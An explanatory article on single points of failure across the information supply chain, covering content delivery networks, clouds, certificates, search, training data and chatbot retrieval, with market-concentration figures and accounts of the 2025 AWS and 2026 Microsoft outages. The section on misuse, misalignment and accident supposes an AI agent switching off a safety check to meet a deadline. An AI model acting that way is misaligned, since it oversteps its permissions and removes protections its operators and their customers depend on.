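# Single points of failure in the information supply chain and how advanced AI could exploit them

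## What is a single point of failure in the information supply chain?

The information supply chain is the series of stages information passes through to reach a reader: creation, storage, delivery, indexing and ranking, use in training an AI model, and display as an answer on a screen. Different kinds of organisation usually run these stages, and some serve a large part of the world's readers. A single point of failure is a component whose failure makes everything that depends on it fail, because nothing independent can take over. Engineers mostly use the term for equipment such as a server or a network cable, but it also fits shared software, an account with the right to publish, or a search index that several products use.

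### From the newsroom to the chatbot

Suppose a reporter at a regional newspaper writes an article about a factory fire. The reporter types it into a content management system, the program a newsroom uses to draft and publish articles. A software company often supplies this program. The published text is stored in a database on computers the newspaper rents from a cloud company. A content delivery network, a company with servers in many cities, keeps copies close to readers so that the page loads quickly. A reader's browser also relies on the Domain Name System, which turns the newspaper's web address into a numerical one, and on a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the site's identity. In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, the Internet engineer Mark Nottingham gives both as examples of functions that inherently involve some centralisation, because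 everyone has to rely on the same answer.

A search company's crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, then copies the article, and the company indexes and ranks it. AI developers also collect web pages, but text gathered for training can affect a chatbot's answers only after they release a model trained on it. To answer questions about this morning's fire, a chatbot needs retrieval, the step in which an AI system looks up documents before it answers.

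When a reader asks ChatGPT what caused the fire, it typically rewrites the question into one or more search queries, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. It sometimes sends these to outside search companies, may follow up with narrower queries, and can cite its sources in the answer. For business and university accounts, the queries may go to Microsoft's Bing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. OpenAI tells publishers to check that their host or content delivery network allows its crawler. A setting at a content delivery network can therefore make an article less likely to appear in ChatGPT's results, even while people can still read it in their browsers.

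*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such answers depend on retrieval. It tested six chatbots over fourteen days in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC stories in six languages. Switching off web search cut accuracy by 31–46%. Of the errors made with search on, 71.5% arose because the chatbot found nothing useful or found a different source with different details. The original article was often unnecessary for well-covered events. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, so other outlets must have carried most of the facts. Retrieval failed most on local details. If only one newspaper covered the factory fire, its article is a single point of failure for anyone who wants to know the cause.

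### Failure and control

Suppose the same newspaper keeps its only archive on one server. If the disk dies, the archive is gone. That server is a single point of failure, though it gives nobody power over other publishers. A large search engine runs in many data centres, so users hardly notice the loss of one, but one company decides what they all see at the top of the page. The search engine is a chokepoint, meaning that so much traffic or trust passes through it that whoever controls it can block or alter what many people receive. Nottingham makes the same distinction, noting that engineers can deal with a cut cable by spreading a function across several components, but that the function may still have a gatekeeper afterwards.

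*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) uses "chokepoint effect" for a state's capacity to limit or penalise other parties' use of a hub, and "panopticon effect" for its capacity to gather information from what passes through the hub. Farrell and Newman found that a state with a hub on its territory does not necessarily have both capacities. The United States and its allies could both monitor international bank messaging and exclude others from it. On the internet, the United States could oblige companies to hand over information but, according to the paper, lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other states off.

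Some points are both. Nottingham observes that cloud companies keep plenty of spare machines but generally run a single codebase and a unified control plane, the system that administers all the machines. A fault in either can affect the spares too. This matters less to customers who can easily switch to another provider or use two at once.

### Hubs and shared flaws

Concern about hubs owes much to a 2000 physics paper, *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, by Albert, Jeong and Barabási. It compared two model networks of equal size. In one, all nodes have roughly the same number of links. The other grows by preferential attachment, meaning that a new node links to an existing node *i* with probability *k*ᵢ / Σⱼ*k*ⱼ, where *k*ᵢ is the number of links node *i* already has. Well-connected nodes therefore gain links faster, and a few become hubs that hold the network together. The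 physicists then removed nodes and measured the average shortest path between those that remained. In the network with hubs, removing the best-connected 5% of nodes doubled the path length, while removing 5% at random left it unchanged, because a random pick nearly always lands on a node with few links.

They repeated the test on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Randomly removing 2.5% of the nodes did not change the path length, but removing the best-connected 2.5%, about 155 nodes, more than tripled it. Removing roughly the best-connected 3% broke the map into fragments. The map is more than 25 years old, and the test measures only whether nodes can reach one another, not whether content has been altered. Researchers have since disputed which statistical curve real networks follow. Farrell and Newman consider the exact curve irrelevant to their argument, which requires only that networks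 be very unequal. They also expect such networks for commercial reasons, because many services become more valuable as more people join and central coordination costs less.

A hub is dangerous because of its position. In *CyberInsecurity*, the security specialists Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) worried instead about computers being too alike. Microsoft Windows then ran on nearly all personal computers, and worms such as Slammer and Nimda spread quickly because the next machine was very likely to be similar. They argued that redundant machines protect well against random faults but do little against an attack that can reach every copy of the same flaw. Protecting against such an attack requires different kinds of systems. They proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or a government.

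The analyst Michael Gartenberg objected, in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, that attackers follow popularity and would turn to the alternatives as these grew. He was probably right about how often each system would be attacked, but the 2003 argument was about how many machines fail together, which a mix of systems still limits. Microsoft later adopted a version of the idea inside its own product. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that the company announced code-scrambling for Windows Vista that year, which makes copies of the same program look less alike to an attacker.

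Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) apply this reasoning to AI models in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. When hundreds of applications use the same model, a systematic bias in it can affect hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time, although those businesses have nothing else in common.

### Missing information and altered information

The US standards agency NIST (2017) defines availability as "timely and reliable access" to information, and integrity as protection against its improper modification or destruction. An availability failure stops people from reaching the information or service, while an integrity failure leaves it reachable but altered, whether or not anyone notices.

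Integrity failures can last much longer than outages. People notice an outage within minutes because their pages do not load, but they may not notice a wrong figure on a page that loads normally. In 2013, David Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* showed that image compression in some office machines had been replacing digits with other, equally crisp digits. Kriesel told TechNewsWorld that the resulting documents looked "perfectly fine" and that the fault had probably existed for years. Integrity failures also take longer to repair. An outage ends when the service comes back, but by the time someone finds an altered text, it may also be in delivery networks' copies, search indexes, other outlets' articles and training data, and fixing the original does not fix those.

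An attacker can delay discovery further by altering material for only some readers. Notepad++ is a free text editor that many programmers use. From June 2025, attackers who had broken into its hosting provider redirected update requests from selected users to their own servers, which supplied a malicious version. They lost access to the hosting server on 2 September, but Security Affairs' *Nation-state hack exploited hosting infrastructure to hijack Notepad++ updates* reports that they used stolen credentials to continue until 2 December. Tom's Hardware's *Notepad++ update server hijacked in targeted attacks* reports that people who downloaded the program by hand from the official site got the genuine version. Checking the site during those months would therefore not have revealed the attack.

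Chatbots make this kind of comparison harder. ChatGPT can use a person's approximate location and saved memories when it rewrites a query, so two people who ask the same thing may get different answers for legitimate reasons. Comparing different chatbots is also difficult, since Suzgun and colleagues found that different models drew on materially different sources for the same questions. A discrepancy between two answers is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

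### Four questions for any point

Four questions help in judging how dangerous a given point is.

- How many people depend on it? The count should include those who depend on it without knowing, such as readers of a chatbot that consults another company's index.
- Who can change it? This means everyone with working access, including contractors, automated systems and anyone who steals a password.
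- How soon would someone notice a change?
- Can anyone undo it, including for people who have already received the altered material?

Hacker and colleagues propose somewhat similar criteria for systemic risk, namely scale, collective harm, irreversibility and complexity. Access and time to discovery should be separate criteria when deliberate tampering is possible.

An invented example shows how the questions combine. A service gives 100 million answers a day. Someone who has gained access alters 0.1% of them, and it takes 10 days for anyone to notice. The number of altered answers delivered is

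100,000,000 × 0.001 × 10 = 1,000,000.

Noticing after one day instead of ten would cut the total to 100,000, and so would altering a tenth as many answers. But altering fewer answers also tends to delay discovery, because people have fewer chances to spot one. Suppose each altered answer has the same small chance *q* of reaching someone who recognises the error and reports it. On average, 1/*q* altered answers then go out before the first report, whatever the daily share. An attacker therefore gains little by going slowly, but a good deal by choosing readers who are unlikely to know the subject, which lowers *q*.

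The total number of wrong answers is also a poor measure of harm, since a wrong opening time matters less than a wrong drug dose. If the same service went down completely for one hour, it would withhold about 4.2 million answers, four times as many, but everybody affected would know and could look elsewhere. The operator in the example can easily correct tomorrow's answers, but to warn the people who received the million wrong ones, it would need a record of what it told each of them.

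Survey data give rough answers to the first and third questions for news readers. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents used chatbots for news each week but 1% called them their main source, so most users have some other way to learn that an answer was wrong. Across 27 markets where 9% used chatbots for news, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source. Those who clicked through were more likely than search engine users to do so in order to verify the news or its source.

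### Misuse, misalignment and accident

The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts both unreliable output and loss of control as malfunctions. For the supply chain, it helps to separate these two. Misuse means people direct an AI system to do harm. Misalignment means the system pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developers and users did not intend. In an accident, no person or AI system aimed at the result or knowingly broke a rule in pursuit of another goal.

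All three could happen at one content delivery network. A criminal might have an AI agent steal an engineer's password and replace files. An agent told to clear a backlog of updates by evening might switch off the safety check that is delaying them. Or an engineer might mistype a setting and make the network serve last month's pages. Readers could see the same wrong page in each case, but the repair differs. Cancelling the stolen password shuts out the criminal, but an agent that disables inconvenient checks may do so at every other company that uses it.

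Accidents of this kind already occur in chatbots' answers. A BBC Hindi article reported that Indian sailors make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English-language sources gave 10–12%. When a model was asked in Hindi about the article's figure, it retrieved an English source and answered from that. Suzgun and colleagues saw similar substitutions in the models of all four companies they tested, which suggests that the companies' retrieval systems share a weakness.

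Hubs, shared flaws and hijacked updates all existed before capable AI, but AI could speed up attacks, allow more attempts at once and lower the cost of skilled work. An agent that can read an unfamiliar system's settings and act on them in minutes leaves defenders less time to respond. More attempts help an attacker, who needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The true figure would be lower for copies of one model, because they tend to try the same things and their attempts are therefore not independent.

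The cost of expert labour may matter most. Geer and colleagues thought a society could protect its few irreplaceable systems by concentrating trained people around them. That works less well if expert labour becomes cheap for attackers, because they can then try large numbers of targets that were once too obscure to be worth a specialist's time, such as the hosting account of a free text editor. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI tools in their cyber operations. Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first, but users remain exposed until they install the repair. When the Slammer worm struck, the repair for the flaw it exploited had been available for six months.

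## How concentrated is each stage today?

Market share is a rough guide to how many people depend on a company, but some surveys measure it by money and others by websites, clicks or visits. Cloudflare, the largest content delivery network, has a quarter of its market or more than four-fifths, depending on which websites the survey includes.

### What the figures count

The usual market shares for cloud computing and storage come from Synergy Research Group, an analyst firm that tracks business spending. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that spending reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 61% of it. Their combined share has barely changed since 2023. It was 61%, 62% and 63% in the third quarters of 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Spending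 is a poor guide to how many readers each provider reaches, though, because a company that trains AI models can spend far more on computing than a newspaper with millions of readers.

W3Techs, which surveys website technology, measures content delivery by looking for reverse proxies, servers that stand between visitors and a website's own machine, as those of a content delivery network do. According to its *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026), Cloudflare serves 83.9% of websites with a known reverse proxy, but only 23.9% of all websites. Most sites have no reverse proxy that W3Techs monitors (74.5% in an earlier count; W3Techs, 2025).

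HTTP Archive's *CDN* (2025) found a similar result by recording how web pages reached a mobile test browser. About 35% of the main page files came through a content delivery network, and Cloudflare delivered 58% of those, or roughly 20% of the total. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) found a much higher 40.0%, but it counted address records in the Domain Name System, so a site with several records was counted several times. A fifth to a quarter is the better estimate of the share of separate publishers that a fault at Cloudflare could affect.

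The measured concentration of certificate authorities also depends on what is counted. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates automatically, serves more than two-thirds of the websites in W3Techs' *Usage of SSL certificate authorities broken down by DNS server providers* (2026). It issued 54.5% of certificates in June 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026). Google's certificate authority ranks first by actual use in the Firefox browser, according to the web security blog Unmitigated Risk. A few very busy sites account for much of that use.

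Most figures for search engines' market share come from the analytics company Statcounter. It counts the visits that search engines send to about 1.5 million websites (Search Endurance, *Search Engine Market Share For 2026*, 2026), so it misses searches that end without a click. These made up 68% of US Google searches in early 2026, according to Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026). Many of the people making those searches may have read only the answer at the top of the page.

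The market for AI assistants is the least settled. ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites fell from about 76% in June 2025 to about 53% in May 2026, while Gemini's rose from under 9% to 27–28%, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives a newer figure of 56.6% for ChatGPT, but it covers only seven assistants, so the higher share does not show a recovery. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) instead measures the visitors that assistants send to other websites, of which ChatGPT still had 76.85% in April 2026 and Gemini 9%. Counts of web visits exclude phone apps and the AI summaries in ordinary search results. Colorlib reports that such summaries appeared on about 48% of tracked Google queries in February 2026, so Google's share of the AI answers people read is probably much larger than Gemini's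 share of visits.

None of these surveys covers code, models or archives, so the table gives sizes for them instead of shares. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the largest host of code repositories, the folders that hold a project and its history. Package registries are public collections of ready-made components that programmers' tools download. The main ones, npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, each have nearly the whole market for their language because the standard installation tools use them by default. Hugging Face is the main public site for datasets and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine lets people see earlier versions of web pages, while Common Crawl, another nonprofit, publishes bulk copies of the web for researchers and AI developers.

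| Stage | Largest suppliers | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing and storage | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | Business spending (suppliers' revenue), third quarter of 2026 | Synergy, in Haranas |
| Content delivery networks | Cloudflare 83.9%; Amazon CloudFront 6.3%, Fastly 3.5% | Websites with a known reverse proxy; Cloudflare July 2026, others December 2025 | W3Techs; W3Techs |
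| Web certificates | Let's Encrypt 67.5%, GlobalSign 21.8%, Sectigo 4.9% | Websites with a known certificate authority, September 2026 | W3Techs |
| Code repositories | GitHub: more than 180 million developers | Users, October 2025 (not a share) | GitHub |
| Package registries | npm (JavaScript), PyPI (Python) | Default source for each language (no survey figure) | – |
| Model and dataset hosting | Hugging Face: more than 2 million models | Public models, late 2025 (not a share) | Hugging Face |
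| Search | Google 91.05%; Bing 5.3%, Yahoo 1.4% | Visits sent to websites; Google October 2026, others September 2026 | Statcounter, in Searchlab and Colorlib |
| Web archives | Internet Archive: 1 trillion pages; Common Crawl: more than 300 billion | Saved pages, late 2025 (not a share) | Internet Archive; Common Crawl |
| AI assistants | ChatGPT 56.6%, Gemini 24.7%, Claude 11.7% | Web visits among seven assistants, October 2026 | Momentic |

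### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Economists often condense such shares into one number, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared market shares, in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight. One firm with 40% of a market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total.

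For the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, the three largest firms contribute

26² + 19² + 16² = 676 + 361 + 256 = 1,293.

Alibaba and Oracle, with 4% each, add 32 points. SpaceX adds 9 with its 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce add 12 with 2% each. Twelve more firms with about 1% each add another 12, bringing the total to 1,358. The remaining firms are so small that together they could add at most 10 points, so the index is about 1,360. Dividing 10,000 by this gives 7.4, so the market is about as concentrated as one with seven or eight equal firms.

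A year earlier the big three had shares of 29%, 20% and 13%, and contributed 1,410 points. Their combined share has hardly changed since then, but their contribution has fallen by 117 points because Google has gained on Amazon, making the three closer in size.

The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, which sets out when the government presumes a merger to be illegal, classifies a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Five equal firms would score 2,000. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, uses a higher threshold of 2,500. Cloud computing scores below both thresholds. AI assistants score about 3,970 based on Momentic's figures, and search scores about 8,110 based on Colorlib's.

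Scores also depend on which websites a survey includes. Internet Society's *Market Concentration* gives content delivery a score of 6,701 across all websites but 3,653 among the 1,000 most popular. Web hosting shows the opposite pattern, with 278 for all websites and 1,388 for the top 1,000. Free plans help explain why content delivery scores higher across all websites, since they attract millions of small sites to one network, while large publishers pay for a wider range of services. Content delivery is becoming more concentrated even among popular sites. Its score for the top 10,000 rose from 2,448 in June 2021 to 3,410 in November 2025, according to *How Consolidation is Eroding Internet Resilience* (Phokeer, 2025).

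### What the index leaves out

A low index score does not rule out dependence on a few providers. The Internet Society's *About the Market Concentration Data* gives the example of a market with 100 providers, in which five have 16% each and the other 95 share the remaining 20%. The market's score is 1,286, which counts as competitive, even though five providers hold 80% of it.

A small supplier can also be very hard to replace. Fastly's 3.5% share adds only 12 points to the index for content delivery, but Fastly delivers PyPI's packages, so a fault there could affect Python programmers everywhere, including many who build AI systems. Let's Encrypt would barely register in a count of revenue because it gives its certificates away, but it serves more than 700 million websites, according to its *Encryption for Everybody*. Its certificates last about three months at most, so those sites regularly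 need new ones. One website can switch easily because other authorities offer free certificates through the same automated system, but it is much less certain that they could take on hundreds of millions of sites at short notice.

Shared suppliers cause a bigger error. When two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, as the Department of Justice explains. The same formula works for two rivals that would fail together. Suppose that ChatGPT and Claude ran entirely on one company's cloud. In an outage of that cloud they would behave like a single assistant, and the index for assistants would rise by

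2 × 56.6 × 11.7 ≈ 1,324,

from about 3,970 to about 5,290. Nothing in the visit figures would have changed.

### Who depends on whom

OpenAI's and Anthropic's cloud suppliers only partly overlap. In late 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon. Anthropic, already a large customer of Amazon, agreed to buy $30 billion from Microsoft and to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. Each company has several suppliers and may be able to move work between them, but both draw on the same few firms. The cloud market is also less varied than market-share figures suggest. Synergy lists Anthropic as a cloud supplier with 2% of the market, even though Anthropic rents much of its computing from larger firms on the list.

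In *The Internet Is Decentralised. The Infrastructure We Depend On Is Not*, Komaitis (2026) argues that people confuse geographical spread with independence. A customer's backup systems may rely on the same provider or login system as its main ones. A newsroom that keeps Claude as a backup for ChatGPT usually cannot find out whether both are running in the same company's data centres on a given day.

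Search has similar overlaps. DuckDuckGo and Yahoo take most of their web results from Bing, so someone who switches from Bing to either of them still searches largely the same index. According to Colorlib, the three together had 7.4% of search in September 2026. This understates Bing's reach because it leaves out the queries that ChatGPT may send to Bing for its users. ChatGPT also uses other sources, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its answers would change if Bing's index did.

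Competing models can also share training text. OpenAI reported in 2020 that filtered pages from Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, the predecessor of the model behind the first ChatGPT, and Wikipedia another 3%. For Meta's first Llama model, released in 2023, two datasets derived from Common Crawl made up 82% of the mix and Wikipedia 4.5%. Developers now disclose much less about their training data, so the current shares are unknown. Common Crawl is a small organisation that sells nothing, so revenue figures leave it out. An error in its collection could still reach models from rival companies, and experiments have shown that even small amounts of poisoned text can affect a model.

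Wikipedia enters the supply chain at several stages. A false sentence there may appear in search results, in the pages an assistant retrieves, and in the training data of the model that writes the answer. A user who checks these sources against each other might find that all three agree, even though they all derive from one edit.

Some companies also operate at several stages. Microsoft owns GitHub, which owns npm, and it also runs Bing and the second-largest cloud. Google is among the leaders in cloud computing, certificates, search and AI assistants, and HTTP Archive found that it delivered 21% of the main page files served through content delivery networks. A separate index for each market does not measure this overlap. If one set of stolen credentials or one faulty internal tool affected several of a company's services, it would cause damage in several markets at once.

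Researchers have measured such chains for ordinary websites. If a website's certificate authority relies on another company for domain name service, the website also depends on that company, without having a contract with it. In a 2020 study summarised by Phokeer, Kashaf and colleagues found that 89% of the 100,000 most popular websites depended critically on at least one outside supplier of domain name service, content delivery or certificates. The three largest suppliers in each category could affect 50–70% of the sites, and indirect links multiplied the reach of large suppliers by up to 25. Those figures are six years old and cover only three kinds of supplier. Adding clouds, search indexes and AI models would lengthen the chains.

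Global market shares can also hide local dependence. In some countries, a large regional company hosts much of what people read but hardly appears in worldwide figures. Relying on it exposes readers there as much as relying on Amazon would.

### Why a few suppliers win

Scale explains much of this concentration. A content delivery network needs servers in many cities before it is useful to anyone, and it needs spare capacity to absorb the floods of junk traffic that attackers aim at its customers. A network that can do this for one customer can do it for thousands at little extra cost, because attackers rarely target them all at once. Growth also brings in money for further expansion. In Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3*, the analyst John Dinsdale describes how new AI services increase demand for the large clouds, which raises their revenue and lets them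 invest more.

Network effects add to concentration where users benefit from one another's presence. Programmers publish on GitHub because other programmers are there to find and improve their work, and developers of open-weight models choose Hugging Face for similar reasons. Search engines learn from what their users click, so the one with the most users has the most data to learn from. Partly for this reason, a US court ordered Google in 2025 to share some of its search data with rivals.

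Security expertise is scarce, too. A regional newspaper cannot easily hire someone to watch for attacks overnight, but it can buy that service from a company that monitors thousands of sites. Phokeer notes that large providers often combine domain name service, content delivery and protection against attacks in one package. This is convenient for the customer, but a mistake in one part can spread to the others.

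Many customers never deliberately choose a provider. HTTP Archive attributes the growth of content delivery networks among smaller sites to free or cheap plans and to web hosts that include a network in their packages. Such defaults can also strongly affect which certificate authority a site uses. In W3Techs' survey, Let's Encrypt has 67.5% of websites overall, but among those that use Cloudflare's domain name service, it has only 29.1% and GlobalSign has 70.5%. Cloudflare obtains certificates for its customers automatically, so few of them are likely to have compared authorities. Part of GlobalSign's share probably belongs to Google, because GlobalSign has vouched for Google's certificates and a survey can easily credit them to the wrong company.

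The same thing happens with search and AI. Bing's share is above 10% on desktop computers worldwide, about twice its share across all devices, according to Search Engine Journal. Windows computers come with Microsoft's browser, which uses Bing unless the owner changes it. Similarweb attributes Gemini's growth to Google's existing products, including its search engine, Android phones and office software. The servers that connect AI agents to outside tools may also move to shared hosts. Earlier research found that market pressures led independent website operators to do so, and *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to measure how concentrated the hosting of these servers is.

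Some of these causes are more durable than others. Despite several well-funded rivals, Google's yearly average share of search has stayed between 89.81% and 92.63% since 2010, according to MPG One's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026). Among assistants, ChatGPT's share fell by more than 20 percentage points in a single year. Casual users, at least, can easily switch assistants, and ChatGPT's main challenger could reach people through products they already had. High concentration among assistants may therefore not last, but a company that already dominates search could replace the current leader.

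### Are large providers safer?

There is a good case that concentration in issuing web certificates has made it harder to tamper with pages on their way to readers. Before free certificates, many small websites sent pages unencrypted, so anyone controlling the connection could read or alter them. The encrypted share of Firefox traffic rose from 39% at the start of 2016 to about 80%, according to Let's Encrypt's statistics, which Willison cites in *10 Years of Let's Encrypt*. Let's Encrypt was not the only cause, but it made certificates free and removed most of the work of setting them up.

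Large providers also adopt improvements faster. HTTP Archive found that content delivery networks sent 29% of main page files over HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's basic protocol, which has encryption built in. Websites' own servers hardly used HTTP/3, and about 21% of requests to them still used the older HTTP/1.1, compared with 2% at the delivery networks. When a delivery network adopts a protocol or repairs a flaw, thousands of customers benefit without doing anything.

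A network's size does not guarantee safe settings, though. HTTP Archive also found that Cloudflare and Amazon's network added fewer security headers on average than Fastly and Akamai, which turn more of them on by default. These headers are instructions a website sends to make a browser block certain attacks. HTTP Archive notes that the number of headers is only a rough sign of security, but the difference suggests that customers of the largest networks still have to configure some protections themselves.

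It is harder to say whether fewer break-ins make up for larger ones. Suppose 1,000 publishers each use a separate small host, and each host has a 2% chance of a serious break-in every year. Attackers reach an average of 20 publishers a year, and almost never more than a few dozen. Now suppose all 1,000 move to one large host with a 0.2% chance. The average falls to two publishers a year, but about once every 500 years attackers can reach all 1,000 at once.

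The large host is clearly the better choice for an individual publisher, but whether it is better for readers depends on the type of failure. If one newspaper's pages are wrong, other newspapers can contradict them, but an attacker inside a shared host could alter all the newspapers' pages consistently. A large host is also a more valuable target, so its risk may be higher than its skill at defence suggests. However, small hosts are less independent than they are in the example, because many run the same software and share its flaws.

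Settling this would take comparable records of break-ins at large and small hosts, including how many customers each break-in affected; evidence about encryption and protocols is not enough. Phokeer accepts that large networks offer "enormous performance, security, and operational benefits" and advises websites to avoid relying on just one, not to abandon them. Cheaper AI attacks may strengthen the case for large providers, since small hosts can no longer rely on being too obscure to attack. But if such attacks drive more publishers to the same few companies, a successful attack on one of those companies will affect more of what people read.

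## How does one failure spread, and why do back-ups fail with it?

The worst outages at large providers tend to begin in something all their spare machines share, such as the software that directs traffic to them. These outages can last much longer than the original fault. In October 2025, a database at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, was unreachable for less than three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen.

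### How AWS lost an address

AWS groups its data centres into regions, and this fault arose in Northern Virginia. Many of AWS's own services there keep their working data in DynamoDB, a database that AWS also sells to customers. Programs look up DynamoDB's numerical addresses through the Domain Name System (DNS), as a browser does for a newspaper's website. AWS often adds machines and removes broken ones, so software keeps the list of addresses up to date. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, that software emptied the list. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how.

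A program called the DNS Planner regularly draws up a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run in separate groups of data centres, so that updates can continue if one group fails. Two of them, here called A and B, interfered with each other:

1. Enactor A picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the one in force, and started applying it to DynamoDB's various addresses. Unusual delays held it up.
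2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Enactor B took one of these and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. Enactor A finally reached the main address for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
4. Enactor B ran its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. This deleted the plan that Enactor A had just put into force, and all the addresses went with it.

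Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. The fault also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. It could happen only because AWS had added spare Enactors for safety, which allowed one to overtake another.

Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. By then the failure had reached EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management system holds a lease on every physical machine and needs DynamoDB to check in with each one every few minutes. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but the leases on their physical machines gradually expired, and EC2 cannot start new virtual servers on a machine without a lease.

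When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew so many leases that they timed out before it could finish, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting new requests and restarting parts of the system, and by 5:28 the system had restored all its leases.

New virtual servers could now start, but many had no working network connection because the system that sends out network settings had its own backlog. This disrupted the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers and regularly test whether each one is healthy. Working servers failed these tests, so the load balancers removed them, then added them back when they passed the next one. This switching overloaded the testing system, and its delays triggered an automatic safeguard that moved traffic away from whole groups of data centres, removing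 more working capacity. Engineers restored that capacity at 9:36 a.m. by turning the safeguard off.

AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., fourteen and a half hours after it began. DynamoDB's own failure lasted only about a fifth of that time. Backlogs, and safety mechanisms that reacted to them, accounted for the rest.

Distance from Virginia gave customers considerable but incomplete protection. Those who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use the copies, although these fell out of sync with the tables in Virginia. But some customers could not log in to the AWS management console in other regions because their sign-in depended on Virginia. Redshift, a data analysis service, rejected some users' queries in every region because a defect made it look up user groups in Virginia. A company could therefore have working spare servers on another continent but be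 unable to log in to manage them.

### Microsoft's crowded gateway

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, lost access to their mailboxes. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the outage affected 74 countries and territories. Microsoft's official times, given in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, run from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 the next, or 23 hours and 50 minutes. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) used traffic data and found a disruption of almost 18 hours, and Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, also reports losing email for nearly 18 hours. Microsoft counted until it considered the service recovered, and many customers had their email back before then.

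Connections to Exchange Online pass through a set of gateway servers. In July, Microsoft installed a Windows fix made specially for them. Microsoft had tested the fix under load, but mainly on weaker hardware, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But under heavy load, it caused tasks inside Windows to wait for one another until a server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines, whose processors have more cores.

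Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says three conditions together exposed the bug: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat and meeting service had shifted to the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says this combination is normal and would have been harmless without the bug. A preliminary report had put the missing capacity at nearly 14% and blamed an unrelated fault.

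When a gateway server froze in the Microsoft 365 outage, the system sent its traffic to servers that were still working, as it should. But those had the same bug and now carried more load, so they froze too. In under two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). This kind of failure speeds up because each lost server adds more load to the rest than the one before it did. If a fraction *f* of equal servers is out and the rest share the traffic, each carries 1/(1 − *f*) times its usual load. That is 1.16 times with 14% missing, which a well-run system can absorb, and five times with 80% missing.

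Microsoft also had barriers that should have kept a failure inside one region, but they did not work, and the preliminary report gave no reason. *Why Localized Failures Go Global*, by Hicks and Collins, analyses an earlier case from the same year, in which a local infrastructure fault disrupted Microsoft 365 worldwide on 2 April.

Recovery was slow for much the same reason as at AWS. Email programs kept trying to reconnect, so waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was months old, so engineers had to write a new update. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November and brought servers back in batches, starting with Asia-Pacific. Microsoft could not move the email traffic elsewhere, because Exchange Online cannot leave this gateway "for scale reasons", as Office Watch quotes the company.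 Other systems may not have enough spare capacity to take over a service this large.

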